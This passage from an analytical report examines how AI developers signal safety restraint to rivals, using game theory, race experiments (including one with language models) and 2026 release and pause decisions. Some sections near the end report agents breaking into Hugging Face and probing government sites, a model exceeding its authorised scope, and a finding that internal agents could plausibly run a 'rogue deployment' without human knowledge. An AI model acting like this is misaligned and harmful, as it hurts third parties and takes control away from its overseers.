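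Honest senders also tend to lose more when they signal restraint. A peaceful state that cuts its army becomes more vulnerable to every other state, including those it was not trying to reassure. A developer that slows down to reassure one rival may lose customers to all its rivals. This makes careful developers reluctant to send strong signals, and careless ones can copy the weak signals that remain.

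The penalty for breaking a promise may also be small. Voters often dislike leaders who back down from a threat, but they have less reason to punish those who break a promise to a rival. Yoder cites experiments in which the penalty for breaking an assurance was smaller than the penalty for backing down from a threat, or absent. A developer's shareholders might also forgive a broken promise that raised profits, although employees or customers who cared about safety might not.

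Observers may also misjudge what a signal is about. Yoder notes that a hostile state wants others to think its cooperative acts concern the issues that matter most to them. A developer could likewise hold back a product in a field where it had little to gain, and let rivals conclude it would also be careful with its most capable models.

### A promise made before the prize grows

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They worry that a country expecting such a threat might start a war to prevent it. Restraint here means not exploiting an advantage, so a state could show it while developing AI as fast as possible.

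In the model, State A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A first chooses how large a signal to send. State B then attacks or waits. If B attacks, each side loses *c*. If B waits, A gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. If A exploits it, B loses *L*, which is more than *c*, and A gains *V* if it is aggressive or nothing if it is restrained. If A leaves its advantage unused, both get 0.

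Suppose *c* is 2, *V* is 10 and *L* is 8. A restrained state would give up at most 2 to avoid the war. An aggressive state would give up as much as 12, because it would avoid the war and then gain 10. Because aggressive states have more to gain from looking restrained, neither a sunk cost nor an instalment cost can reveal which type A is.

Tied hands and reducible costs can still prevent the war. If A would lose at least *V* by exploiting its advantage, even an aggressive A leaves it unused, so B can safely wait. These signals reveal whether A is aggressive only in the special case where an aggressive state would rather fight now than leave a later advantage unused.

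Patell and Guest identify two difficulties. The first is that the prize may grow after the promise. If AI makes a country ten times richer, a penalty worth 10% of its income when it made the promise will be worth only 1% when it is tempted to break it. The second is that a state that dominated the others would care less about its reputation with them.

The second is that intentions change, because new leaders take office or existing ones change their minds. Suppose there is a probability *p* that a state that is restrained now will have become aggressive by the time it gains the advantage. B's expected loss from waiting is then *pL*, so B waits only if *p* is at most *c*/*L*, or 25% here. If the chance of such a change is 5% a year, *p* reaches 23% after five years and 26% after six. B would therefore trust the signal only if the advantage were less than six years away.

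Patell and Guest apply this condition to tied hands, where it seems too pessimistic. A penalty of at least *V* deters an aggressive state, so it should also deter one that has just become aggressive. Changing intentions are a problem if B is relying on A's good character, or if new leaders value the prize at more than the penalty.

Uncertainty about the prize makes reassurance easier. Other countries may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will gain it, or that the United States would use it against them. If B puts the probabilities that these are true at 50%, 50% and 80%, the chance of the worst outcome is 20%, below the 25% at which B would attack. A modest signal could then add a useful margin of safety. Patell and Guest suggest combining measures such as diplomacy, stronger congressional control over the use of force, and appointing officials with records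 of restraint.

They also consider more speculative measures. In one, the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. That country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. In another, which they call a *foreclosure guarantee*, the United States would make exploitation impossible, for example by building only AI systems that could not or would not help with it. Other countries would then have to verify the systems they knew about and make sure there were no secret ones.

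### What carries over to firms

The main result also applies to companies. Money already spent is weak evidence of restraint when the prize is large, but a penalty for breaking a promise can deter even a developer with bad intentions. The penalty is also easier to enforce against a company, which normally has to obey the courts, than against a dominant state, which might take back its deposit by force.

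A developer could also make the penalty grow with the prize. Patell and Guest suggest that a state might add to its deposit as its economy grows. A developer could do this automatically by pledging shares. If the developer were worth $20 billion, a pledge of 5% of its shares would equal a fixed penalty of $1 billion. If its value rose to $200 billion, the pledged shares would be worth $10 billion, while the fixed penalty would still be $1 billion.

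Changing intentions are at least as serious a problem for companies, which can replace their leaders or be sold. But a company that distrusts its rival will usually race faster rather than start a war, so a restrained developer has less to gain from reassuring it and will give up less to do so. *Decoding Intentions* adds that companies and governments may judge sacrifices differently. A government may see a delay as a large sacrifice when the company gave up little.

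### How a signal loses its meaning

Developers also send signals unintentionally. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, uses the term *beneficence signalling* for all the ways developers can express that their technology and methods benefit society. These include ethical principles, audits and fairness scores, but outsiders can treat anything a company visibly does or fails to do as evidence. Employees, competitors, customers and regulators may interpret the same act differently. For example, a regulator might see a delay as caution, while a competitor sees it as technical trouble.

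Rosenstock argues that a statement of good intentions signals nothing by itself. It is informative only if developers who make it behave better than those who don't, and that difference can shrink. Suppose 20 of 100 developers are careful, and all 20 publish safety principles, along with 10 careless ones. A developer that has published principles then has a 67% chance of being careful. If another 50 careless developers notice that publishing principles wins trust and do the same, the chance falls to 25%, even though the careful developers behave as before.

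Only a narrow range of signals is useful. If a signal takes few resources or is easy to fake, careless developers will adopt it. If it takes too many, careful developers that send it may not survive the competition. Rosenstock suggests that well-meaning companies could use their technical leadership to make a good signal standard practice, after which its absence would also be informative.

### Disclosure

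A costly signal is evidence of a developer's intentions because of what the developer gives up to send it. Disclosure gives others a fact, such as how much computing time the developer used for safety tests. It can be informative even if the developer gives up nothing by disclosing, as long as others can check the fact.

Suppose three developers spend 30%, 20% and 10% of their budgets on safety, and each can prove its figure at no cost. If all three stay silent, outsiders will guess 20% for each. The first developer therefore gains by publishing its figure. Outsiders then guess 15% for the other two, so the second publishes as well, and outsiders can infer the third's figure from its silence. If nobody can check the figures, all three can claim 30%, and outsiders learn nothing from the claims.

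Many real disclosures lie between these extremes. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* examines Anthropic's report on its tests of two models and finds that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some of these results depend on internal testing methods or very large computing budgets. Similar practices are common across the industry, and Anthropic disclosed more in some respects than OpenAI and Google. Such a report may be entirely accurate, but a rival that distrusts the developer has little means of checking it.

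### When revealing capability adds to the danger

A team can reassure a rival by proving that it spends on safety, but it may alarm the rival if it proves how capable it is. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman compare races in which teams know nothing about capabilities, know only their own, or know everyone's. They conclude that the danger increases as teams know more.

A simple version of their model shows why. Two teams have random capabilities, with every value in a range equally likely, and each picks a safety level (its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins). The team with the higher value of capability minus safety wins. Suppose each team cares only about winning safely. If both capabilities are public, the leader can't set its safety level above its lead in capability without risking a loss, because the other team could cut its own safety to zero and overtake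 it. The table gives the average chance of disaster.

| What each team knows | Capabilities between 0 and 2 | Capabilities between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | 0% | 50% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

Real developers know at least roughly what their own models can do, so the last two rows matter most for disclosure. In the first column, publishing both capabilities raises the average danger from 33% to 42%, but the danger varies widely between races. If the leader is ahead by only 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80%, but a leader ahead by 1 or more can be completely safe. In the second column, where differences in capability are smaller, the good and bad effects of publication cancel out.

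Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study a race in which the team that performs better is more likely to win but not certain to. They find that revealing capabilities can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending partly on how close the rivals turn out to be. Rivals that discover they are close may cut back on safety to get ahead, while rivals that discover they are far apart have less reason to.

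Teams in these models choose their safety levels only once, so they cannot use what they learn to enforce an agreement. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can, which is why earlier disclosure helps them. Revealing capability is therefore more likely to help rivals if they already have an agreement to enforce, and more likely to do harm if they don't.

### What inspectors learn

An inspection can show that a developer is keeping an agreement, but it may also expose secrets that help the developer's rivals. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control between states. An agreement needs enough transparency to prove compliance, but not so much that it threatens the security of the state under inspection. If no level of inspection meets both requirements, the states keep arming even though both would be better off with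 an agreement.

The earlier chicken example, in which a developer discovers each breach with probability *d*, can illustrate this. Suppose the discoveries now come from inspections, which leak information that costs the inspected developer *l* per round until a discovery ends them. Keeping the agreement is then worth 3 − *l* instead of 3, and the developer keeps it only if

*d*(1 − *l*) ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

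With a discount factor δ of 0.9, the left-hand side must be at least 11%.

| Inspection | Chance of discovering a breach | Cost of leaks per round | *d*(1 − *l*) | Does restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reports | 10% | 0 | 10% | No |
| Occasional visits | 30% | 0.3 | 21% | Yes |
| Full access to code and computing logs | 90% | 0.9 | 9% | No |

Written reports reveal too few breaches. Full access reveals nearly all of them, but it leaks so much information that the developer has little reason to preserve the agreement. Occasional visits work in this example, but if they revealed only 20% of breaches and the loss from leaks were 0.5, no form of inspection would be good enough.

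Inspectors who revealed less could improve the trade-off. If they had full access but told rivals only whether the developer was complying, the harm from leaks might fall from 0.9 to 0.2, which would raise the result from 9% to 72%. *Decoding Intentions* similarly advises governments and companies to consider whether, how and through which channels to reveal a capability. Rivals would still have to trust the inspectors, whose reports they could not check.

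### Signalling a condition

In a game of chicken, a convincing signal of unconditional restraint harms the sender by encouraging its rival to press on. Suppose a developer agrees to pay a penalty of 1.5 in every round in which it presses on. Pressing on alone is then worth 2.5 to it, less than the 3 it gets from mutual restraint, so its promise is believable. But it can then expect its rival to press on, which leaves it with only 2. Actions that destroy a developer's ability to race, such as selling computing equipment, are especially convincing and carry the same risk.

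The developer needs to signal that its restraint is conditional. It could agree to pay the penalty only if it pressed on first, so that it could respond to a breach without penalty. The threat to respond would still be weak, since the developer would get 2 from giving way to a determined rival and only 1 from fighting it. A second penalty of 1.5 for giving way would reduce the payoff from doing so to 0.5 and make the threat believable. Yoder, drawing on Schelling, describes the same combination in diplomacy, where "stop or I'll shoot" works only if the target also believes that stopping will keep it safe.

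Such a pledge is risky when monitoring is imperfect. Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though this makes war more likely. A developer that had bound itself to answer every breach would also have to press on after a false alarm. If its rival had made the same pledge, the penalties for backing down would keep both from giving way, and both would get 1 in every round until someone with the authority to cancel those penalties established that there had been no breach.

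## Experiments and simulated races

Researchers have run safety races with simulated players, people and language models, all of which sometimes reason differently from how the theory assumes. In most of these races, players can see much more about their rivals than AI developers can see about theirs.

### Races between imitators

*To regulate or not* uses evolutionary game theory, in which simulated players tend to copy others who earn more instead of working out a best reply. In each round, two developers share a market worth *b* in proportion to their speeds. A developer that plays Safe pays *c* and advances one step, while one that plays Unsafe pays nothing and advances *s* steps, where *s* > 1. The first to complete *W* steps wins a prize *B*. A developer that always plays Unsafe risks a setback that wipes out all its earnings, and one that plays Unsafe only some of the time faces a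 proportionally lower risk.

Customers discover Unsafe play with probability *p* in each round and then refuse the product, so a Safe rival gets the whole market. With *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5, the row developer earns the following per round, before any prize or setback.

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 + 2.4*p* |
| Unsafe | 2.4(1 − *p*) | 2(1 − *p*²) |

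The model has three strategies: always safe, always unsafe and conditionally safe (tit-for-tat). Strategy A beats strategy B if a single newcomer playing A is more likely to take over a population playing B than a single newcomer playing B is to take over a population playing A.

In a short race of 100 steps for a prize of 10,000, the prize is worth about 100 per step and the market at most 4 per round. Players would earn more if they all played Safe once the setback risk exceeds 1 − 1/*s*, or 33%. But safe strategies beat always unsafe only above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78%, because Unsafe players keep winning the prize. The chance of being caught hardly affects this threshold, because a developer that is caught loses that round's sales but keeps its lead. According to the model's formulas, the threshold for always safe is 77.5% if customers never discover Unsafe play and 76% if they always do.

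Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) confirm in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* that conditional restraint does not help in a short race either, because a player that responds one round late never catches up. More competitors make the problem worse, since one Unsafe player is enough to beat all the Safe ones. With five developers, the threshold rises from 78% to 94%.

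In a race of a million steps, the prize is worth only 0.01 per step, so sales matter most and discovery has a large effect. The table gives the setback risk above which each result holds.

| Chance of being found out per round | All Safe earns more than all Unsafe | Always safe beats always unsafe | Conditionally safe beats always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 64% | 25% |
| 25% | 47% | 40% | 23% |
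| 50% | 33% | 0% | 17% |

Discovery helps always-safe players most because they gain the customers of a rival that is caught. A conditionally safe player that has switched to Unsafe can be caught too, so it gains less.

When customers discover nothing, conditional restraint succeeds at a much lower setback risk than unconditional restraint. But the model assumes that a conditional player always sees its rival's last move, even when customers don't. If the player knew only what customers knew, it would never respond, and its threshold would be 64% instead of 25%. The model therefore gives little support to conditional restraint when investment is hidden from rivals as well as customers.

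*To regulate or not* also concludes that regulators may need to encourage risk-taking in long races. With no discovery and a setback risk between 25% and 50%, conditional restraint spreads even though everyone would earn more by playing Unsafe. This conclusion is based only on the developers' own earnings, and in the basic model a setback harms only the careless developer.

In an extension, the setback also destroys the careful rival's earnings. With no discovery, the threshold for conditional restraint then rises from 25% to 50%, so Unsafe play spreads more easily. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, by contrast, a shared disaster could make a firm hold back even when unobserved. The results differ because an Unsafe player here loses everything in a setback whether or not the damage is shared, so sharing the damage gives it no new reason for care and only makes the careful player poorer.

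Han and colleagues add players that always play Safe and slow down any rival that has just played Unsafe, though doing so also slows themselves down. If the sanction stops both players completely and the prize is large, this strategy beats always playing Unsafe when the setback risk is above 33%, which is also when Safe play is better for everyone. Weaker sanctions can fail, and sanctions can also suppress Unsafe play where taking the risk would have benefited everyone. Rewards for Safe play avoid that suppression. Both schemes require players to see what their rivals did in the previous round.

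Uneven competition may reduce Unsafe play even when players cannot see each other's investment. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places players in networks and gives them only two unconditional strategies, Safe and Unsafe. Unsafe play falls at almost all levels of risk when a few players have many competitors and most have only a few. A regular grid, where everyone has the same number of competitors, makes almost no difference. Players still need to see how much their neighbours earn to copy the successful ones.

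### People in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online to play a version of this race. The 340 who completed the experiment each played one race against an anonymous partner. The payoffs per round were those in the first table with *p* = 0. Each race lasted at least five rounds and, from the fifth round on, had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which gives an average of nine rounds.

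The player who had advanced further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, which cost them everything they had earned in the race. The risk of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. After each round, players saw both sides' moves, earnings, accumulated risk and progress, so only their rival's next move was hidden.

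The table compares the incentives with what people did from the second round on. The predictions come from an evolutionary model of the experiment, which Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) reconstructed in *Humans Are More Diverse*.

| Maximum risk | Average earnings if both always play Safe | Average earnings if both always play Unsafe | Predicted Unsafe play | Observed Unsafe play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
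| 10% | 59 | 61 | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 2% | 56% |

The model predicts Unsafe play at 60%, although both players would do better by playing Safe, because a small lead wins the whole prize. Against a rival that always plays Safe, one Unsafe round is enough to win, and in a nine-round race it carries a setback risk of less than 7%. At 90%, the model favours conditional restraint because a player who responds to an Unsafe rival one round late stays half a step behind, loses the race and keeps its earnings, while the winner will probably lose everything.

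Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main questions. The first was whether people would play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They did not, and the groups differed by only 0.03 standard deviations. The second was whether people who chose riskier gambles in a separate task would play Unsafe more often. The gambles did not predict their choices in the race.

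The researchers added the 10% group later, after people had not behaved as the original model predicted. Unsafe play was about a third of a standard deviation higher in this group than in each of the others, a difference that was just significant. But the three groups were recruited at different times, and 69% of the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% and 43% of the other two. The differences between the groups were no longer significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

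The better-known findings come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after seeing the results. These analyses used 2,888 decisions from the second round on. A player's odds of playing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just played it, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%. Players who opened with Unsafe also tended to play it more later, but this association weakened once the analysis included the rival's moves and the players' positions.

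Players may react to their rivals less than it appears. In the planned regression, which gave each pair its own baseline, the estimated reaction of players who had just played Safe was about half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance. Some pairs may have played Unsafe more than others throughout, which would make each player seem to be responding to the other.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just played Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter (*p* = 0.048), but this result was not significant without a control for the first move (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, those who were further ahead were slightly more likely to play Unsafe again. Playing Unsafe also puts people in the lead, so the effect of being ahead is hard to separate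 from the effect of how they had already played.

The experiment suggests that people often match a rival's recklessness when they can see it, and that a large increase in private risk may not stop them. It provides less evidence about reputation, because each person played only one race, with one partner, and so could not carry a record into another. Repeated play might also bring people closer to the theory, as it did somewhat in the entry-deterrence experiment.

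### Language models in the race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same race and compared 60 sequences of play from each model with those of 340 people. Each model played both sides. Its prompt included the round, the maximum risk, the current state of the race and both players' previous moves, so the models also had full information about the past.

The table shows how often each kind of player chose Unsafe in the first five rounds. The last column gives the weight of the rival's previous move in a statistical model that used five facts about the race to predict each choice. A seventh language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, chose Unsafe about as often as the other two Gemini models.

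| Player | Unsafe play | Weight of rival's previous move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe almost as often as people did, but its choices were much less correlated with its rival's. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe in nearly every round when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Because both sides followed this rule, each side's last move reflected the level of risk and so predicted the other's next move. This correlation makes Claude Opus 5 misleadingly appear to respond strongly to its rival.

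People also varied much more than any one model. The researchers sorted the sequences into 11 common patterns, and human sequences fell into all 11. Claude Opus 5 followed only two, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three. A simulation with copies of one model would therefore miss much of the human variety, even if its average matched the human average.

The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players, using the two GPT models. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe in 16%, 27% and 22% of decisions respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily with group size. Adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompts, so the researchers could not isolate the effect of another competitor.

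These choices are weak evidence about what AI companies would do, partly because small changes to the prompt had large effects. The researchers described the company's executive on a six-level scale of willingness to take risks. Moving from the most cautious level to the most risk-taking raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

The models may also have misunderstood the game. In a separate test, the researchers questioned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, about the race. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Its play also changed when the researchers told a different story about the same game or swapped the letters that stood for Safe and Unsafe. They did not give the test of rules and calculations to the seven models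 in the main comparison, which may have understood the race better.

Even a model that analysed the race perfectly would not have a company's investors, employees or legal duties, and it would lose nothing from a setback. The results are more relevant to companies that might let such models make competitive decisions, since two models with the same instructions could behave very differently.

### Partners who make mistakes

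Economists have tested noisy observation more directly in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) sometimes reversed a participant's chosen move. In the noisiest sessions, they did this one time in eight. Partners saw only the resulting move, so they could not tell an accidental defection from a deliberate one.

People cooperated considerably more when the payoffs made cooperation an equilibrium. In those cases, the successful strategies were lenient, which means not retaliating after the first apparent breach. Many were also forgiving, which means trying to return to cooperation after punishing.

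At the same error rate, a partner who means to cooperate appears to breach in one round out of eight, and one who means to defect appears to breach in seven out of eight. A single apparent breach is therefore 7 times as likely from the second partner as from the first. Two in a row are 49 times as likely, and a cooperative partner produces them in a given pair of rounds only once in 64. A lenient strategy that waits for the second breach before punishing prevents most mistaken punishments and still catches a constant defector quickly.

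However, a patient rival can exploit leniency. In the chicken table, if a developer retaliates only after two breaches in a row, a rival that pressed on in every second round would average 3.5 without errors, compared with 3 for holding back. Leniency therefore works best when most apparent breaches are accidents. In a safety race, each tolerated breach could also cause the disaster, a risk that these experiments did not include.

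*The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) compared three kinds of observation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma: accurate observation of past moves, noisy public signals, and noisy private signals.

People kept cooperating under all three kinds of observation, even though private signals could have destroyed cooperation, since a partner who never saw the signal may mistake punishment for a new breach. They used more complex and more lenient strategies when signals were noisy than when they saw moves accurately. This is encouraging for AI developers because their information about one another is mostly private. But the participants received a signal of the same known quality in every round, whereas a developer may go months without useful evidence and may not know how far to trust the evidence it gets.

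### Claims about hidden investment

The experiments therefore test only some parts of the theory of hidden investment. The table lists the closest evidence for five claims.

| Claim | Closest evidence | How it differs from hidden investment |
|---|---|---|
| Players match a rival's recklessness | Fernández Domingos and Han | Players saw every past move |
| Restraint can survive noisy evidence | The two studies of noisy prisoner's dilemmas | The noise was known, and there was no race or disaster |
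| A record of toughness deters challengers | The entry-deterrence experiment | Challengers saw a complete and accurate record |
| Groups provide a public good if they name who must contribute | The minimal-contributing-set experiment | It tested agreement in advance, not the detection of breaches over many rounds |
| Costly signals make intentions believable | Quek's survey | People judged threats of war, not promises of restraint |

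None of these studies varied how long a breach stayed hidden, so the critical detection lags in Fudenberg and Koh's models remain untested, as does their prediction that faster detection can do harm when trust is low. None of them tested whether observers can learn from audits of unknown quality, or whether a reputation for safety wears out when an ordinary developer can cut corners unseen.

Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding transparency, monitoring and commitment to their race. Researchers could, for example, show each player the rival's moves only after a delay, and compare delays of one, three and five rounds. They would probably also have to change the prize, because if a half-step lead wins 100 units, a player could press on once near the end and win before the rival found out, even with a short delay. If earnings instead grew gradually with a player's lead, and either player's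 recklessness could end the race for both, the experiment could measure how long a delay people tolerate before they stop holding back.

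## Release decisions by AI developers

The table shows roughly what an AI developer can learn about a rival without special access.

| Visible to rivals | Usually hidden from them |
|---|---|
| Release dates, and who may use a model | Finished models that only the developer's own staff use |
| Scores on public tests | Scores of unreleased models |
| Prices | Spending on safety |
| Published policies and safety reports | Whether staff follow the policies |
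| Delays the developer announces | Delays it never announces |

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. For that report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how the companies used those models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without human knowledge. A rival that saw only releases, scores and prices could not have judged this risk.

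Such a report also goes out of date quickly. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* dates its first exercise to February and March, so readers in May learned about the situation about two months earlier. The next exercise, which examined Anthropic, ran from August to October.

That second exercise showed that outsiders can miss a change in a developer's speed. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, gives the range of uncertainty as 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. Someone who saw only public models could have argued that the rate had not changed, apart from a jump at one model.

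Independent confirmation came in November 2026, when METR published its estimate, about a year after the period it used as a baseline. Six weeks before METR's estimate, Anthropic had itself reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, but its report helped only rivals who trusted Anthropic. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether a lag this long would prevent joint pacing depends on how dangerous racing is.

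Developers' own safety reports only partly make up for rivals' inability to see each other's investment. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument using non-public material and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR also reviewed the August edition, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, and it found that the public edition understated how much development was speeding up. Rivals should therefore treat these reports as noisy signals that may lean in the developer's favour.

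### Pledges that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic have both made their restraint depend on their rivals. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards it must have before it releases a model with dangerous capabilities. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it announced that it "may adjust" these requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that such a release has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

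This is a mild form of conditional restraint. The clause applies only to releases, so a rival could race internally without triggering it. OpenAI also does not threaten to punish anyone. However, the clause ties OpenAI's standard to that of the least careful developer. Suppose safeguards run from 0 to 10 and OpenAI is at 8. If a rival releases a dangerous model at 5, OpenAI may lower its safeguards to just above 5, and if another then releases one at 2, to just above 2. Only the condition about overall risk could prevent these reductions.

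In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. It dropped this pledge in February 2026, arguing in the new policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, the "developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

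Making a pause conditional on having a significant lead, rather than on a rival's conduct, can prevent a pause that every developer wants. At most one developer can have a significant lead, so if all of them adopted this condition, none would pause in a close race. Developers also cannot be sure whether they meet the condition, because they cannot see their rivals' unreleased models. Suppose a developer's best model is three months ahead of anything its rival has released, and there is an even chance that the rival has an internal model four months ahead of its public ones. The developer can then be only 50% sure that it leads at all.

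The new policy put more weight on published risk reports, including the ones METR reviewed. Anthropic thus replaced a pledge meant to bind it with more disclosure. The pledge had bound the company only weakly, since the company could rewrite it with no penalty except damage to its reputation.

### Models held back from release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a small version. The company feared people would use the full model for spam and disinformation. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

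OpenAI publicly announced that it was delaying the release of the full GPT-2 model, so everyone could see the delay. The delay cost OpenAI little because the company had no product based on GPT-2 to sell, and the announcement brought it a lot of press coverage. A less restrained laboratory might have done the same for the attention, so the delay was weak evidence of restraint, whatever OpenAI's motives were.

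Connor Leahy, a student who said he had reproduced the full model, decided not to publish it and wrote that conversations with OpenAI staff had helped change his mind. His account is direct evidence that OpenAI's arguments influenced someone, but he was not a commercial rival. Two Brown University graduates, by contrast, published their own reproduction in August, before OpenAI released the original.

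Anthropic's first delay was much less visible. Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

In 2022, rivals could read Anthropic's research papers about its experimental assistants, but they could not easily tell whether Anthropic was deliberately delaying a release or had not finished the product. Anthropic explained the delay only after it had ended. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT is therefore not evidence of how a developer responds to a rival it knows is holding back.

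Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 is a strong signal of restraint only if the company expected to lose a lot by waiting. It may have given up a great deal, since ChatGPT won an enormous early lead among consumers, but few people in 2022 expected a chatbot to become so popular so quickly. A less restrained developer would probably have released Claude if it had foreseen ChatGPT's success, but it might also have waited if it expected little revenue.

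When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said it would limit access to selected organisations so that they could find and repair weaknesses in important software before attackers with similar models exploited them. Anthropic gave up most of the sales a general release would have brought, though it could still charge these organisations and use the model internally.

Other motives could have led to the same decision. A developer might restrict such a model because it fears being sued after an attack, or because it lacks the computing power to serve everyone. The restriction also signalled to potential customers and investors that the model was exceptionally powerful. Outsiders could see that Anthropic restricted the model, but they could not see which of these considerations was decisive.

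In September 2026, OpenAI imposed a similar restriction, limiting the full hacking capabilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. This may not have been a response to Anthropic, because OpenAI had already treated an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as a high cyber risk in February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Both companies faced the same new danger, which could explain their similar precautions.

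### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Other incidents followed. By late September, both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing their reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*).

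Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI said in August it had paused part of this training for two weeks. OpenAI added in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Rivals could read these announcements but could not confirm that the training had stopped. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after the hold on the largest run ended, so anyone watching only its releases would have had little reason to suspect a pause.

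It is also uncertain how much the two-week pause set the developer back. Two weeks is about 15% of a three-month release cycle, but engineers may have used the time for other work. A less restrained developer might also have paused after its agents attacked another company, if only to avoid lawsuits and further damage to its own business.

Anthropic may have slowed down because OpenAI paused, or the two developers may have responded separately to similar problems. Anthropic had disclosed security breaches by its own models in July and had its own reasons to pause.

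OpenAI paused again in September, saying it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

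Shelving a nearly finished model is a more visible sacrifice than slowing a training run, and competitors could use the gap to win customers. But OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so it lost only the improvement from one version to the next. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so an ordinary developer might shelve it too. If a restrained developer would shelve such a model 90% of the time and an ordinary one 60% of the time, the decision raises an observer's estimate of the probability that OpenAI is restrained from 50% to only 60%.

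OpenAI's competitors continued to launch models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, initially with restricted access, on 30 September. Developers prepare such launches for months, so the timing does not show that either company was exploiting OpenAI's troubles.

### A proposal to slow down together

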